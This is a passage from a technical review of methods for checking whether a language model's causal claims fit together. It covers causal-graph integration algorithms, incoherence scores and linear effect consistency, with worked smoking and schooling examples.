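| 7 | 6 | 5 |

There are about 784 billion DAGs over eight variables, so even the answers in the first row rule out nearly all of them. But a further answer is incoherent with the first two only if it contradicts every remaining graph, and it is hard for one answer to contradict 25,648 varied graphs. Passing after two queries with little in common is therefore weak evidence of coherence. These inputs all came from a true graph and were coherent by construction, so the counts measure how many graphs still fit a set of coherent answers, not the probability of detecting an incoherent model.

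The joint graphs that fit all the answers so far can also help the tester choose the next question, which should be about something those graphs have in common. In the smoking example, both remaining graphs have an effect between tar and mutations, so a model that denied an effect in either direction would contradict its earlier answers. Asking only whether tar affects mutations would not reveal a contradiction, because the graphs differ on that point and either answer would fit one of them. Nair and colleagues recommend that scientists experiment where the graphs differ, because scientists want to narrow down the list.

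When the sets of variables overlap little, there may be few such questions. For sparse graphs of 15 variables split between two inputs, at least 90% of the solutions agreed on only 38% of the possible edges at the lowest overlap, compared with about 95% at the highest.

A link can also appear in almost all the joint graphs, but a test needs one that appears in all of them or none. Nair and colleagues ran ION-C on two rounds of the European Social Survey, using eight questions about welfare from one round, eight about fairness from the other and eight that were in both. They got 2,046 joint graphs. Of these, 1,984 had a direct link between two questions that were never asked in the same round: whether the government is responsible for older people's standard of living, and how fair the pay of the top 10% of earners is. If a language model had supplied the two input graphs and then denied that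 link, its answer would be surprising but still coherent, because it would fit the other 62 graphs.

A language model's answers can include causal directions and confounding, whereas independence tests on a dataset often can't tell whether *X* causes *Y*, *Y* causes *X* or something else causes both. *Integrating overlapping datasets using bivariate causal discovery* (Dhir and Lee, 2019) shows how much this extra information helps. In its smallest example, the true graph is *X* → *Y* → *Z*, with one dataset covering *X* and *Y* and another covering *Y* and *Z*. Independence facts alone left 63 possible joint graphs. Adding the directions of the two arrows cut this to 8, and adding the fact that neither pair is confounded cut it to 1. For example, an extra arrow from *X* to *Z* would make *X* a common cause of *Y* and *Z*, which is ruled out because that pair is unconfounded.

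They repeated the comparison on 20 random six-variable graphs, with error-free inputs. The table gives the average number of joint graphs left.

| Variables shared, out of six | Independence facts only | Directions added | Each pair's effect and confounding checked too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 650.5 | 27.0 | 15.9 |
| 3 | 402.0 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 230.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Most of the gain comes from the causal directions, so a tester who can use only one kind of question should ask about those rather than about confounding.

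### What happens when the inputs conflict

Researchers who combine datasets expect conflicts, because statistical tests on limited data produce errors. To get a good graph anyway, they have developed several ways to correct or work around these errors. Anyone testing coherence has to be careful with these repairs, because the test is meant to measure the conflicts.

Tillman and Spirtes (2011), in *Learning equivalence classes of acyclic models with latent and selection variables*, observe that ION assumes its inputs don't contradict each other, which is rarely true of real samples. Their algorithm, IOD (Integration of Overlapping Datasets), works from the datasets instead of finished graphs. Where several datasets contain the same variables, IOD pools the results of the independence tests by Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the *p*-values from *k* tests, multiplies the sum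 by −2 and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom.

Suppose two datasets both measure smoking and exercise, and the tests for an association give *p*-values of 0.08 and 0.04. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the second dataset shows an association. The pooled *p*-value is about 0.02, so IOD would treat smoking and exercise as associated in both.

Pooling makes sense for repeats of a single question. But if the tester pools answers across different queries, a language model that gives opposite answers about smoking and exercise in different contexts will look consistent. Pooling also doesn't resolve conflicts like the one among the three smoking answers, where the model never answers the same question in two ways.

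Another approach lets the constraints conflict and looks for the best compromise. In 2014, Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Järvisalo, in *Constraint-based Causal Discovery*, gave each independence or dependence found in the data a weight, and had a solver find the graph *G* that minimises

Σ *w*(*k*), summed over every constraint *k* that *G* violates.

They tried three sets of weights. The first requires every dependence to hold and satisfies as many independences as possible. The second gives every constraint a weight of 1. The third uses log-odds, so a constraint with probability *P* given the data has weight log *P* − log(1 − *P*). In simulations with six variables, the log-odds weights were the most accurate of the three when hidden common causes were possible. The method also allows feedback loops, but this generality makes it slow. Problems with seven variables took up to half an hour, and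 many with eight took several hours.

A tester could get similar weights by asking each question repeatedly and using the log-odds of the answer. An answer the model gives in 14 of 15 runs gets a weight of log(14/1), or about 2.6. An answer it gives in 8 of 15 gets log(8/7), or about 0.13, so the first counts roughly 20 times as much. An answer that never varied would have infinite weight, so the tester has to set a cap. If the third smoking answer varied the most across runs, the solver would keep the first two and violate the third.

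If the minimum is zero, the answers are coherent. A minimum above zero means they are incoherent, and a larger value means greater incoherence. The resulting graph should be interpreted more cautiously, because it is the best compromise between the model's answers and may not be a graph the model itself ever gave. The solver rejects the answer that the model repeated least consistently, but that answer could still be true, since a model can repeat a false answer 15 times.

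### Combining observation and intervention

If a tester mixes questions about what goes together in ordinary life with questions about what would happen in an experiment, the answers can look contradictory when they are not. In the banana example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a model would be right to say both that bananas and migraines go together in the woman's diary and that they would not go together if she ate bananas on days picked at random.

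*Constraint-based Causal Discovery from Multiple Interventions over Overlapping Variable Sets* (Triantafillou and Tsamardinos, 2014) presents COmbINE, an algorithm that takes datasets covering different variables, in which experimenters may have set some of the variables. COmbINE first runs FCI on each dataset. It then looks for a single mixed graph that would produce all the results, given that an intervention removes every arrow into the variable the experimenter sets.

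For the bananas, the mixed graph banana ↔ migraine explains both datasets. Random assignment removes the edge with an arrowhead at banana, so the association disappears. No graph fits the reverse pattern, an association in the experiment but none in the diary, without exact cancellation, because the arrow from banana to migraine needed to explain the experiment would also produce an association in the diary.

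COmbINE turns each feature of the input graphs into a logical formula about edges, arrowheads and tails in the joint graph, then passes the formulas to a satisfiability solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. COmbINE outputs one summary graph. Solid edges are present in every joint graph that fits, dashed edges are present in only some, and missing edges are absent from all. The solid and missing edges are the ones worth asking the language model about.

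When the formulas conflict, COmbINE sorts them by how strongly the data support them. It then adds them one at a time, starting with the best supported and skipping any that conflict with those already added. This is fast, but one strong formula can exclude several weaker ones that are consistent with each other. Minimising the total weight of the violations avoids that problem.

COmbINE also handles larger problems than an earlier solver that allows feedback loops, from *Discovering Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables* (Hyttinen, Hoyer and colleagues, 2013). On 50 random networks of 14 variables, with up to three direct causes per variable, COmbINE finished 49 and the earlier solver finished none.

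COmbINE can handle sparse networks of up to 100 variables, partly by limiting the length of the paths it considers. Triantafillou and Tsamardinos used a limit of three edges by default. The limit can make the solver report a conflict when only a longer path would explain an association, or miss a conflict that involves a longer path. Its result is then not a proof, so a coherence test should turn the limit off and use fewer variables.

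### Finding the answers that conflict

If 56 answers about triples are incoherent, a useful first step in finding which ones conflict is to look for a minimal conflicting subset. No joint graph fits all the answers in such a subset, but one would fit if any single answer were dropped. The three smoking answers are an example, because they conflict as a group but any two of them are compatible.

To find a smallest conflicting subset, we go through the answers one at a time, removing each and running the solver on those that remain. If they still conflict, we leave that answer out for good; otherwise we put it back. For eight variables and 56 triples, this takes 56 runs. If the model had also said that smoking stains the fingers, we would drop that answer, because the conflict remains without it.

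Computer scientists call these subsets minimal cores. Hyttinen, Saikko and Järvisalo (2017), in *A Core-Guided Approach to Learning Optimal Causal Graphs*, worked out seven general patterns that they follow in causal problems, each with at most four variables besides those held fixed. The simplest has three statements. Take the sprinkler and the rain, within one season, and suppose someone claims that:

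- the sprinkler is independent of the rain
- the sprinkler is independent of whether the pavement is wet
- the sprinkler and the rain become dependent once you know whether the pavement is wet

Learning about the pavement can create a dependence between the other two only if the pavement is a collider between them or is downstream of such a collider. Either way, the sprinkler would affect the pavement or share a cause with it, so the sprinkler and the pavement would not be independent. Any two of the statements can be true together. In the researchers' simulations, the seven patterns were enough to solve every problem of up to four variables, so a tester could look for them directly in small sets.

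A single core doesn't show which of its members is false, but several cores together can be more informative. One example in the 2017 paper has eight equally weighted constraints. The solver finds a core of four and then another of three, with one constraint in both. Dropping that constraint leaves seven that a single graph satisfies. As in ION, a set that includes at least one member of every core is a hitting set. The smallest hitting set gives the fewest answers that would have to be dropped for a single graph to fit the rest.

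An answer shared by many cores may still be true, because the model may have several false beliefs related to it. A core is useful in practice because it narrows down which questions the tester should ask again. Repeating three questions in ten new wordings takes far fewer queries than doing the same for 56.

### From statements to graphs

All these algorithms except the pair test take as input graphs or independence facts derived from data. A language model's statements don't mean quite the same things, so translating them carelessly into these inputs can create conflicts or hide real ones.

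The most common mistake is to mistranslate a "no" answer. In a graph that FCI learns from data, a missing edge between tar and mutations means that the two are independent, at least once certain other variables are held fixed. It therefore rules out confounding as well as effects, while "neither affects the other" rules out only effects. A model can coherently answer that smoking causes both tar and mutations and that neither of those affects the other. But if the tester enters the last answer as a missing edge, ION-C will report a conflict, because the missing edge rules out a common cause and smoking is one. The correct translation is that the joint graph has no directed path between tar and mutations in either direction. The three smoking answers are incoherent under both translations.

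Arrows have a similar problem. Triantafillou and Tsamardinos explain that an arrow in the ancestral graphs that PAGs summarise means only that one variable causes the other, perhaps indirectly, and that each pair of variables can have only one edge between them. If smoking affects cancer only through tar, but a genotype also confounds smoking and cancer, the ancestral graph must include the arrow smoking → cancer, so it doesn't show that the effect runs only through tar.

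This would be enough to hide the conflict in the smoking example. Suppose the model adds to each of its first two answers that a genotype confounds smoking and cancer. Every directed path from smoking to cancer would still have to pass through both tar and mutations, so the third answer would still be impossible. But converting the first two answers to ancestral graphs would add an arrow straight from smoking to cancer in each, and a joint graph with separate routes through tar and mutations would appear to fit them. To preserve the claims that smoking causes cancer only through tar and only through mutations, a tester has to give the solver the original mixed graphs or write the claims as rules about directed paths.

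A test also needs a rule for effects that a model's answer leaves out. If the answer lists smoking → tar → cancer and doesn't mention a direct effect of smoking, it may be ruling one out or leaving the question open. It is safer to ask about the direct effect and enter only what the model states. *I-CAM-UV* (2026) describes a method that takes mixed graphs in which some relationships are undetermined and lists every DAG that agrees with the determined ones. The undetermined pairs impose no constraint, and a test should treat "I don't know" the same way.

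The test can also use dates from the prompts. *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (Bang and Didelez, 2025) extends IOD to use variables grouped into ordered tiers, such as childhood, middle age and old age, where nothing in a later tier can cause anything in an earlier one. If the questions have no dates and the subject involves feedback, as with income and health, a solver that allows loops is fairer.

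An algorithm that matches variables by name will treat two variables called "smoking" as the same, even if one is whether a person smokes and the other is how many cigarettes they smoke a day. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) addresses how to join causal models whose shared variables differ in level of detail.

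## Scoring how far a set of yes-or-no causal claims is from coherent

Most integration algorithms report only whether some joint graph fits all the answers, and for almost every real set of answers, none does. Seven variables form 21 pairs, so a tester who asks about the effect and the confounding in each pair collects 42 answers. A language model that got each answer right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would have about a 12% chance of getting all 42 right, and one wrong answer is often enough to make the set incoherent. A model that guessed every answer would almost certainly give an incoherent set too. To tell these two models apart, we need a score for how far a set of answers is from coherent.

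### Running one method on different sets of variables

Faller and colleagues developed scores of this kind for causal discovery algorithms. They call an algorithm self-compatible if the graphs it produces from different subsets of the variables are consistent with each other. Testing this means rerunning the algorithm on different columns of a dataset, rather than on different rows as statisticians often do. It can expose errors that no choice of rows would.

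Suppose, in an example modelled on theirs, that advertising makes people smoke and that smoking and asbestos both cause lung cancer, but advertising and cancer happen to be uncorrelated in the population. The PC algorithm is a standard method that infers a graph from independences and assumes there are no hidden common causes. From data on smoking, asbestos and cancer, it would correctly conclude that smoking causes cancer. From data on advertising, smoking and cancer, it would conclude that advertising and cancer both cause smoking (advertising → smoking ← cancer). Smoking causes cancer in the first graph and cancer causes smoking in the second, so at least one graph is wrong. Collecting data on more people wouldn't reveal the error, because advertising and cancer are uncorrelated in the whole population.

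Faller and colleagues define two kinds of compatibility between graphs. Integration algorithms check the first, graphical compatibility. The second, interventional compatibility, also takes the data into account. A graph and a dataset together often let us calculate the size of an effect, for example by comparing smokers and non-smokers of the same age. Graphs are interventionally compatible if a single causal model could produce both the data and every effect calculated this way.

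Graphs can be graphically compatible without being interventionally compatible. For example, suppose one graph covers smoking, age and cancer, another covers only smoking and cancer, and neither has any arrows. The second is a marginal graph of the first, and both imply that smoking has no effect on cancer. But the larger graph also implies that comparing smokers and non-smokers of the same age gives the true effect. In real data that comparison shows a large effect, and smoking can't have both a large effect and no effect on cancer in the same causal model.

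Two graphs can also give the same effect without being graphically compatible. Suppose one graph has genotype → smoking, genotype → cancer and smoking → cancer, and another has only smoking → cancer, with no confounding. Leaving genotype out of the first graph adds smoking ↔ cancer, which the second graph lacks, so the two are not graphically compatible. But "genotype" might cover two genes that people inherit independently, one affecting smoking and the other cancer. Then genotype doesn't confound smoking and cancer, and both graphs give the same effect of smoking on cancer when applied to the data.

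If every graph satisfies the Markov condition for the data, graphical compatibility guarantees interventional compatibility. A tester who has a language model's yes-or-no answers but no data can check only graphical compatibility.

### Two scores and what they predicted

Each notion has its own score, and zero is best for both. The graphical score starts from the algorithm's graph over all the variables. For each of *k* subsets, it compares the marginal graph of that full graph with the graph the algorithm produces from the subset alone:

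graphical score = (1/*k*) × Σ (number of edges that differ on subset *i*)

A tester could score a language model in the same way. Suppose the model's full graph is smoking → tar → cancer with smoking ↔ cancer, where the two-headed arrow marks confounding. When asked about each pair separately, the model answers smoking → tar, tar → cancer and smoking → cancer, all without confounding. The full graph's marginals for tar and cancer and for smoking and cancer each include a two-headed arrow that the model's pair answers lack. The differences for the three pairs are therefore 0, 1 and 1, and the score is their average, 2/3.

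The interventional score is the proportion of variable pairs on which the graphs disagree, counting only pairs for which at least one graph determines an effect. The graphs disagree on a pair if a statistical test finds that their effects differ, or if only one of the two graphs, the full graph or the subset's own, allows the effect to be calculated from the subset.

Faller and colleagues simulated 100 datasets to test whether these scores predict real errors. Each dataset had 1,000 samples of ten variables, with three more variables hidden. They ran Repetitive Causal Discovery (RCD), an algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, on 40 random subsets of five variables. They used half the variables in each subset because graphs over very small subsets often leave most edges undecided, and graphs over nearly all the variables barely differ from the full graph.

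The data met all of RCD's assumptions, but many of the graphs it produced were still interventionally incompatible. Datasets with worse interventional scores also tended to have more errors in the full graph. Dense graphs could raise both the score and the number of errors, so the researchers adjusted for the density of the true graph. The partial correlation was 0.52, so the score accounted for about 27% of the remaining variation in errors.

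They also used the score to choose between two settings of RCD's statistical thresholds. The setting with the lower score gave the more accurate graph for 68% of the datasets and the less accurate one for 28%, where the two scores were usually close. For the remaining 4%, the two settings were equally accurate.

The scores were less reliable for choosing between PC and another algorithm, greedy equivalence search. The graphical score picked the more accurate algorithm for 43% of datasets and the less accurate one for 25%. The interventional score did worse, picking the more accurate algorithm for 28% and the less accurate one for 40%. Both algorithms assume no hidden common causes, but leaving out variables creates them, so the graphs can conflict even when the algorithm works perfectly on the full set. A tester who asks a language model for graphs over subsets without allowing two-headed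 arrows would create the same problem.

The researchers then used real data, measurements of signalling proteins in single cells that Karen Sachs and colleagues published in 2005. A reference graph exists for these proteins. FCI appears twice in the table because the researchers ran it with two independence tests, one that assumes linear relationships and a more flexible one based on kernels.

| Algorithm | Interventional score | Graphical score | Distance from reference graph |
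|---|---|---|---|
| RCD | 0.0 | 6.65 | 84 |
| FCI, linear test | 0.82 | 6.5 | 62 |
| FCI, kernel test | not computed | 0.0 | 24 |
| PC, kernel test | not computed | 0.68 | 20 |

These algorithms output different types of graph, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The low graphical scores belonged to the two most accurate graphs. But FCI with the kernel test scored a perfect zero and was still far from the reference graph. RCD had a perfect interventional score and the worst graph of all, probably because its full graph didn't determine any effects, so nothing could contradict it.

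Faller and colleagues say they give no guidance on what score is good enough or when to reject an algorithm's output. Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *How PC-based Methods Err*, reached a similar conclusion about a score that needs less computation. Their score is the share of an algorithm's own independence tests that agree with the graph it outputs, so 1 is best. It takes less than a second to compute for eight variables. On a dataset of car specifications, PC produced a graph with no visible conflicts, but the score was 0.917, so some of PC's tests contradicted the graph.

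They argue that the lack of a clear cutoff is a theoretical limit on what anyone can detect without knowing the true graph. Changes in the score can still be informative. In their simulations, the score approached 1 as the sample grew if the algorithm's assumptions held, but levelled off below 1 if there was hidden confounding. Similarly, a tester could check whether a language model's score keeps improving as each majority answer is based on more repeats.

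### Three rules for a list of pair claims

The scores from Faller and colleagues need the algorithm's graph over all the variables. Jahn and Janzing designed an incompatibility score for language models and human experts who answer only about pairs. It applies to complete lists, in which every pair has an answer about the effect and another about confounding. They draw all the answers as one statement graph and check it against three rules:

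- **No loops.** Following the one-way arrows never leads back to the starting point.
- **Chaining.** If one-way arrows lead from *A* to *B* through other variables, the list also has *A* → *B*.
- **Confounding.** If a confounding path connects *A* and *B*, the list also has *A* ↔ *B*. A confounding path has an arrowhead at each end and no colliders, as in *A* ← *C* → *B* or *A* ↔ *C* → *B*.

The chaining rule follows from treating pair answers as total effects, barring exact cancellation.

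A list that satisfies all three rules is coherent, because the statement graph can serve as the joint graph. But a coherent list can still break the confounding rule, although Jahn and Janzing state otherwise. The rule rejects correct claims about a chain such as smoking → tar → cancer, because the list has arrows from smoking to both tar and cancer.

The incompatibility score is the smallest number of arrows, of either kind, that we would have to add or delete to make the list obey all three rules. Reversing an arrow counts as two edits, a deletion and an addition.

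### Scoring a four-variable list by hand

Suppose a language model gives these answers about smoking, tar in the lungs, mutations in lung cells and lung cancer. It might have answered that cancer affects smoking because many people quit after a diagnosis.

| Pair | Effect | Confounding |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking, tar | smoking → tar | no |
| Smoking, mutations | smoking → mutations | no |
| Smoking, cancer | cancer → smoking | no |
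| Tar, mutations | none | yes |
| Tar, cancer | tar → cancer | no |
| Mutations, cancer | mutations → cancer | no |

The list breaks all three rules. Smoking → tar → cancer → smoking is a loop, and another loop goes through mutations. Smoking affects tar and tar affects cancer, but the list has no arrow from smoking to cancer. Tar ↔ mutations → cancer is a confounding path, but the list has no two-headed arrow between tar and cancer.

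The most natural repair takes four edits. We reverse the arrow between cancer and smoking, which counts as two edits. Smoking is now a common cause of tar and cancer, because it also affects cancer through mutations, so we add tar ↔ cancer. For the same reason, we add mutations ↔ cancer.

Three edits are enough, though. Deleting all three arrows that touch cancer leaves smoking → tar, smoking → mutations and tar ↔ mutations, which together obey every rule.

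Two edits are not enough. If one of them deletes cancer → smoking, smoking still affects cancer through tar and through mutations. Adding smoking → cancer is then the only single edit that satisfies the chaining rule, but it leaves tar ↔ cancer missing. If we keep cancer → smoking, we have to delete one arrow from each loop, and this always breaks the chaining rule. For example, deleting tar → cancer and mutations → cancer leaves cancer → smoking → tar with no arrow from cancer to tar.

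The incompatibility score is therefore 3. The smallest repair is a poor description of lung cancer because it rules out both tar and mutations as causes, so a tester shouldn't treat it as a correction.

### Computing the score for longer lists

Seven variables allow 63 possible arrows, 42 one-way and 21 two-headed. A computer can easily check all 41,728 ways of making three or fewer edits, but there are about 128 billion ways of making exactly ten.

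No known method avoids this kind of growth in every case. Weller, Komusiewicz and colleagues proved in *On Making Directed Graphs Transitive* that finding the fewest edits that satisfy the chaining rule alone is NP-hard, even for graphs without loops. Jahn and Janzing's problem includes this one, because a list without loops that has a two-headed arrow between every pair already obeys the confounding rule, leaving only the chaining rule to satisfy.

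The difficulty depends mainly on how many edits the list needs. Weller and colleagues give an exact algorithm for the chaining rule whose running time grows as 2.57*ᵏ*, where *k* is the number of edits. That factor is about 13,000 for ten edits and 2 trillion for thirty. Jahn and Janzing argue that this growth matters little for testing, because a list that needs many edits is highly incoherent whatever the exact number.

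They therefore use a faster approximation that deals with one rule at a time:

1. **Remove loops.** Put the variables in order, placing any with no incoming arrows at the front and any with no outgoing arrows at the back. If neither kind exists, take the variable with the largest surplus of outgoing over incoming arrows and place it next from the front. Then delete every arrow that points backwards.
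2. **Satisfy the chaining rule.** Keep deleting the one-way arrow whose removal most reduces the number of arrows the rule says are missing. When no deletion helps, add the missing arrows.
3. **Satisfy the confounding rule.** Do the same with the two-headed arrows, leaving the one-way arrows fixed.

In the smoking example, every variable starts with both incoming and outgoing arrows, so the procedure puts smoking first because it has two outgoing arrows and only one incoming. The final order is smoking, tar, mutations, cancer, and the only arrow pointing backwards is cancer → smoking. After deleting it, the procedure finds that smoking → cancer is missing. Deleting a single arrow wouldn't fix this, because smoking would still affect cancer by the other route, so the procedure adds the missing arrow. It then adds tar ↔ cancer and mutations ↔ cancer. This makes four edits, one more than necessary.

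A diamond, as Weller and colleagues call this pattern, has two routes from one variable to another but no direct arrow between them. Adding one arrow repairs a diamond, while deletion takes two edits. They prove that if a graph contains no diamonds, deletions alone can always achieve the smallest number of edits. In the smoking example, adding an arrow satisfies the chaining rule with the fewest edits, but it then requires two more two-headed arrows. The approximation misses a repair with fewer total edits because it doesn't consider confounding until the one-way arrows are final.

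Jahn and Janzing prove that the approximate score is never lower than the exact score, because its edits always produce a list that obeys all three rules. They also prove that it is zero exactly when the exact score is zero. The approximation can therefore overstate how incoherent a list is, but it always shows correctly whether the list breaks any of the rules.

### Simulations with known errors

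To see how the score responds to mistakes, Jahn and Janzing generated random causal graphs, hid some of the variables and worked out the correct answer for every remaining pair. They then introduced errors one at a time by picking a possible arrow at random, one-way or two-headed, and adding it if it was absent or deleting it if it was present.

The average score rose steadily with the number of errors. For small or sparse graphs, it was close to the true number of errors, and the number of hidden variables made little difference. For larger and denser graphs, it tended to be too high.

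They attribute the excess to the approximation. Undoing every error would restore the correct list, so if that list obeys the rules, the exact score can't be higher than the number of errors. The confounding rule may also contribute, since it sometimes rejects correct lists. The score therefore doesn't measure how many answers are wrong. A large dense list that scores 12 may have fewer than 12 errors, and a list with many false answers can score low if those answers are coherent. The score is better for comparing lists that cover the same variables and make similar numbers of claims.

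### Lists that pass by claiming too much

A model gets a perfect score of zero if it claims both an effect and confounding between every pair of variables, with each effect running from the alphabetically earlier variable to the later one. The chaining and confounding rules only require arrows to be present, so this list cannot break them, and the fixed order rules out loops. The only list from a language model that scored zero in Jahn and Janzing's tests also had both kinds of arrow between every pair.

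Random directions do fairly well on a list this small. Four variables have six pairs, so there are 64 ways to choose the directions, and 24 of them contain no loops. A model that claimed an arrow between every pair and guessed the directions would score zero 38% of the time. The smoking list contains fewer claims, with five one-way arrows and one two-headed arrow. Those arrows can be arranged among four variables in 1,152 ways, with at most one one-way arrow per pair, and only 12 of them score zero, so a random arrangement would pass about 1% of the time.

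A model that answers "no effect" and "no confounding" for every pair also scores zero, because its answers contain no arrows that could conflict. The three rules can't rule out such a list, but data can if the variables are correlated.

Jahn and Janzing respond by also reporting scores for only the lists with a density of at most two thirds. Density is the number of arrows in a list divided by *n*(*n* − 1), the largest number possible for *n* variables if no variable has an arrow to itself. The smoking list has 6 of 12 possible arrows, so its density is 50%. Jahn and Janzing also tell models in the prompt to answer yes about confounding only if it accounts for most of the correlation. This discourages dense lists, but it can also create violations, because the confounding rule applies to weak confounding as well as strong.

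A cutoff still treats a list with 65% density the same as one with 30%, although the test may be easier for the denser list to pass. It is better to report the number of one-way arrows, the number of two-headed arrows and the score for every list, along with how random lists of the same density would score.

Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, build a random baseline for a related problem. They count how many of the independences implied by a graph are false in a dataset, and they argue that aiming for zero is unrealistic. To judge whether the count is high, they shuffle the graph's variable names many times and count again each time. A graph does well if few of the shuffled versions have a count as low. They found that graphs from experts and from discovery algorithms often did no better than this baseline.

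To check an incompatibility score against chance, a tester should move the arrows, keeping the number of each kind fixed but choosing their pairs and directions at random. Shuffling the variable names would not work, because the score depends only on the pattern of arrows. If smoking and cancer swapped places everywhere in the list above, the score would still be 3. If 1,000 lists with randomly moved arrows have a median score of 9 and only 20 of them score 3 or less, then a score of 3 is good evidence that the model's answers fit together better than chance. It would not be evidence of this if half of the lists scored 3 or less.

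Eulig and colleagues also check whether a graph could have failed their test. They count how many shuffled graphs imply exactly the same independences as the original. If many do, the graph is hard to falsify, and passing the test means little. For pair claims, the share of shuffled lists that score zero serves the same purpose. It was about 1% for the smoking list and 38% for the list that claimed everything.

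Jahn and Janzing also break the score down by the step that made each edit. A tester should report this breakdown because a loop is always a contradiction in a set of acyclic claims, while a missing two-headed arrow may result from how the prompt defines confounding or how strict the confounding rule is.

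## Checking whether numerical effect estimates fit together

Asking for numbers instead of yes-or-no answers removes most of the contradictions that the incompatibility score counts. For example, a language model might claim that smoking deposits tar, that tar causes cancer, and that smoking has no effect on cancer. As yes-or-no answers, these claims conflict unless a direct effect of smoking exactly cancels its effect through tar. Once each claim has a number, we can calculate that direct effect, and a joint model that includes it fits all three claims.

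### From total effects to direct effects

In a linear model, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus a noise term, which stands for everything outside the set. For smoking, tar and cancer, the equations are:

- smoking = *N*₁
- tar = γ₂₁ × smoking + *N*₂
- cancer = γ₃₁ × smoking + γ₃₂ × tar + *N*₃

Each γ is a direct effect. The noise terms can be correlated, which represents confounding. In matrix form, the system is **X** = Γ**X** + **N**, where Γ contains all the direct effects.

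A language model asked about pairs of variables estimates total effects instead. We can put its estimates into a matrix *A*, with the variables in causal order, a column for each cause and a row for each effect. Here the estimates are 0.5 for the effect of smoking on tar, 0.4 for tar on cancer and zero for smoking on cancer.

| | Smoking | Tar | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Smoking** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
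| **Tar** | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| **Cancer** | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

The diagonal contains ones because raising a variable by one unit raises that variable by one unit. The zeros above the diagonal mean that no variable affects any variable earlier in the order.

Jahn and Janzing show that with three variables, only one total effect differs from the direct effect. The total effect of smoking on cancer is its direct effect plus the product of the other two effects, so the direct effect must be 0 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.2. The joint model is not contradictory, but it is hard to believe, since smoking would have to protect against cancer by some route that bypasses tar, exactly offsetting the harm from tar.

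The same calculation works for any number of variables. Γ contains the effects along single arrows, Γ² the effects along routes of two arrows, Γ³ those along routes of three, and so on. The total effects are the sum of all of these:

*A* = *I* + Γ + Γ² + Γ³ + … = (*I* − Γ)⁻¹

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The sum ends because an acyclic graph has no endless routes. Rearranging gives the direct effects:

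Γ = *I* − *A*⁻¹

A matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros above it has exactly one inverse. Every list of claims that is consistent with one causal order therefore gives exactly one set of direct effects, as Jahn and Janzing prove.

### Why the claims always fit

Seven variables have 21 pairs, so a tester who collects one claimed effect per pair needs all 21 claims to solve for the 21 direct effects and has none left to check the others against.

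Data on the variables doesn't provide a check either, because the joint model's noise terms can have whatever correlations are needed to reproduce the observed ones. If the claimed effects explain too little of an observed correlation, confounding in the same direction can make up the difference, and if they explain too much, confounding in the opposite direction can offset the excess.

The model's claims can still contradict each other if the tester asks for more than one number per pair of variables. If the model in the smoking example were also asked for the direct effect of smoking on cancer with tar held fixed, any answer other than −0.2 would conflict with its earlier claims. Jahn and Janzing note that a single joint model may not exist once the list includes claims about larger sets of variables.

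Claims about confounding can also make a list testable. Suppose a model's output is that smoking affects tar by 0.5 standard deviations, that tar affects cancer by 0.4, and that neither pair is confounded. Any other route from smoking to cancer would confound tar and cancer, so, barring cancellation, the correlation between smoking and cancer must be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the correlation in the data is 0.35, at least one claim is wrong. *Cross validating causal discovery via leave one variable out* uses predictions of this kind to test causal discovery algorithms. Causal models of *X* with *Z* and of *Y* with *Z* are often enough to predict how *Y* varies with *X*, and the prediction error is a continuous score.

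If the directions in a list of pair effects form a loop, no causal order fits them, so the acyclic calculation doesn't apply. Some research does cover linear models with feedback. *Causal Discovery of Linear Cyclic Models from Multiple Experimental Data Sets* (2012), for example, combines datasets that cover overlapping variables. For an acyclic list, though, a test needs a standard other than whether a joint model exists.

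### Less confounding in the larger model

Jahn and Janzing use the plausibility of the joint model as their standard. They postulate that a joint model should generally not be more confounded than its pairwise marginal models.

In a causal model of only ice cream sales and violent crime, the whole association is confounding. Adding temperature to the model makes the common cause observed, so no confounding is left. Adding variables should usually reduce confounding. If a language model's claims imply a joint causal model that needs *more* confounding than the pairwise models do, the claims become less plausible as they are combined.

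To test this, we need to measure confounding in both kinds of model. Assume that every variable is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so that a covariance is the same as a correlation. For a single pair, with the cause listed first:

pair confounding = (correlation − claimed total effect)²

For the joint model:

joint confounding = (correlation − claimed total effect − back-door part)²

The back-door part is the correlation produced by common causes within the set. Each common cause comes before both members of the pair and affects them by separate routes. The back-door part is calculated by multiplying the direct effects along each such pair of routes, then adding up the products for all the common causes.

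The compatibility score compares the two measures over all pairs:

compatibility score = Σ (pair confounding − joint confounding)

A negative score violates the postulate, and Jahn and Janzing treat it as evidence that some of the claims are wrong. They treat a positive score as inconclusive, because the claims could imply a joint model that is plausible but false.

If one variable has a much larger variance than the others, the pairs that include it dominate the sum, and with four or more variables this can change the sign of the score. A tester should therefore standardise the data and convert the claimed effects to standard deviations, unless the prompt already asks for the effects in those units.

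### A worked example

Jahn and Janzing illustrate the score with three variables whose correlations are all 0.5 and a list of claimed effects, also 0.5 for every pair. Suppose the variables are schooling, income and health, in that causal order.

The direct effects of schooling on income and of income on health are both 0.5, the same as the claimed totals. Schooling's effect on health through income is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Its claimed total effect on health is 0.5, so its direct effect is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

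Schooling is therefore a common cause of income and health. It raises income by 0.5 and, separately from its effect through income, raises health by 0.25, so the back-door part for that pair is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The other two pairs have no back-door part, because no variable comes before schooling.

| Pair | Correlation | Claimed effect | Unexplained in pair | Back-door part | Unexplained in joint model |
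|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling, income | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Schooling, health | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Income, health | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 |

Squaring the unexplained parts gives a total pair confounding of zero and a total joint confounding of 0.015625, so the score is −0.015625.

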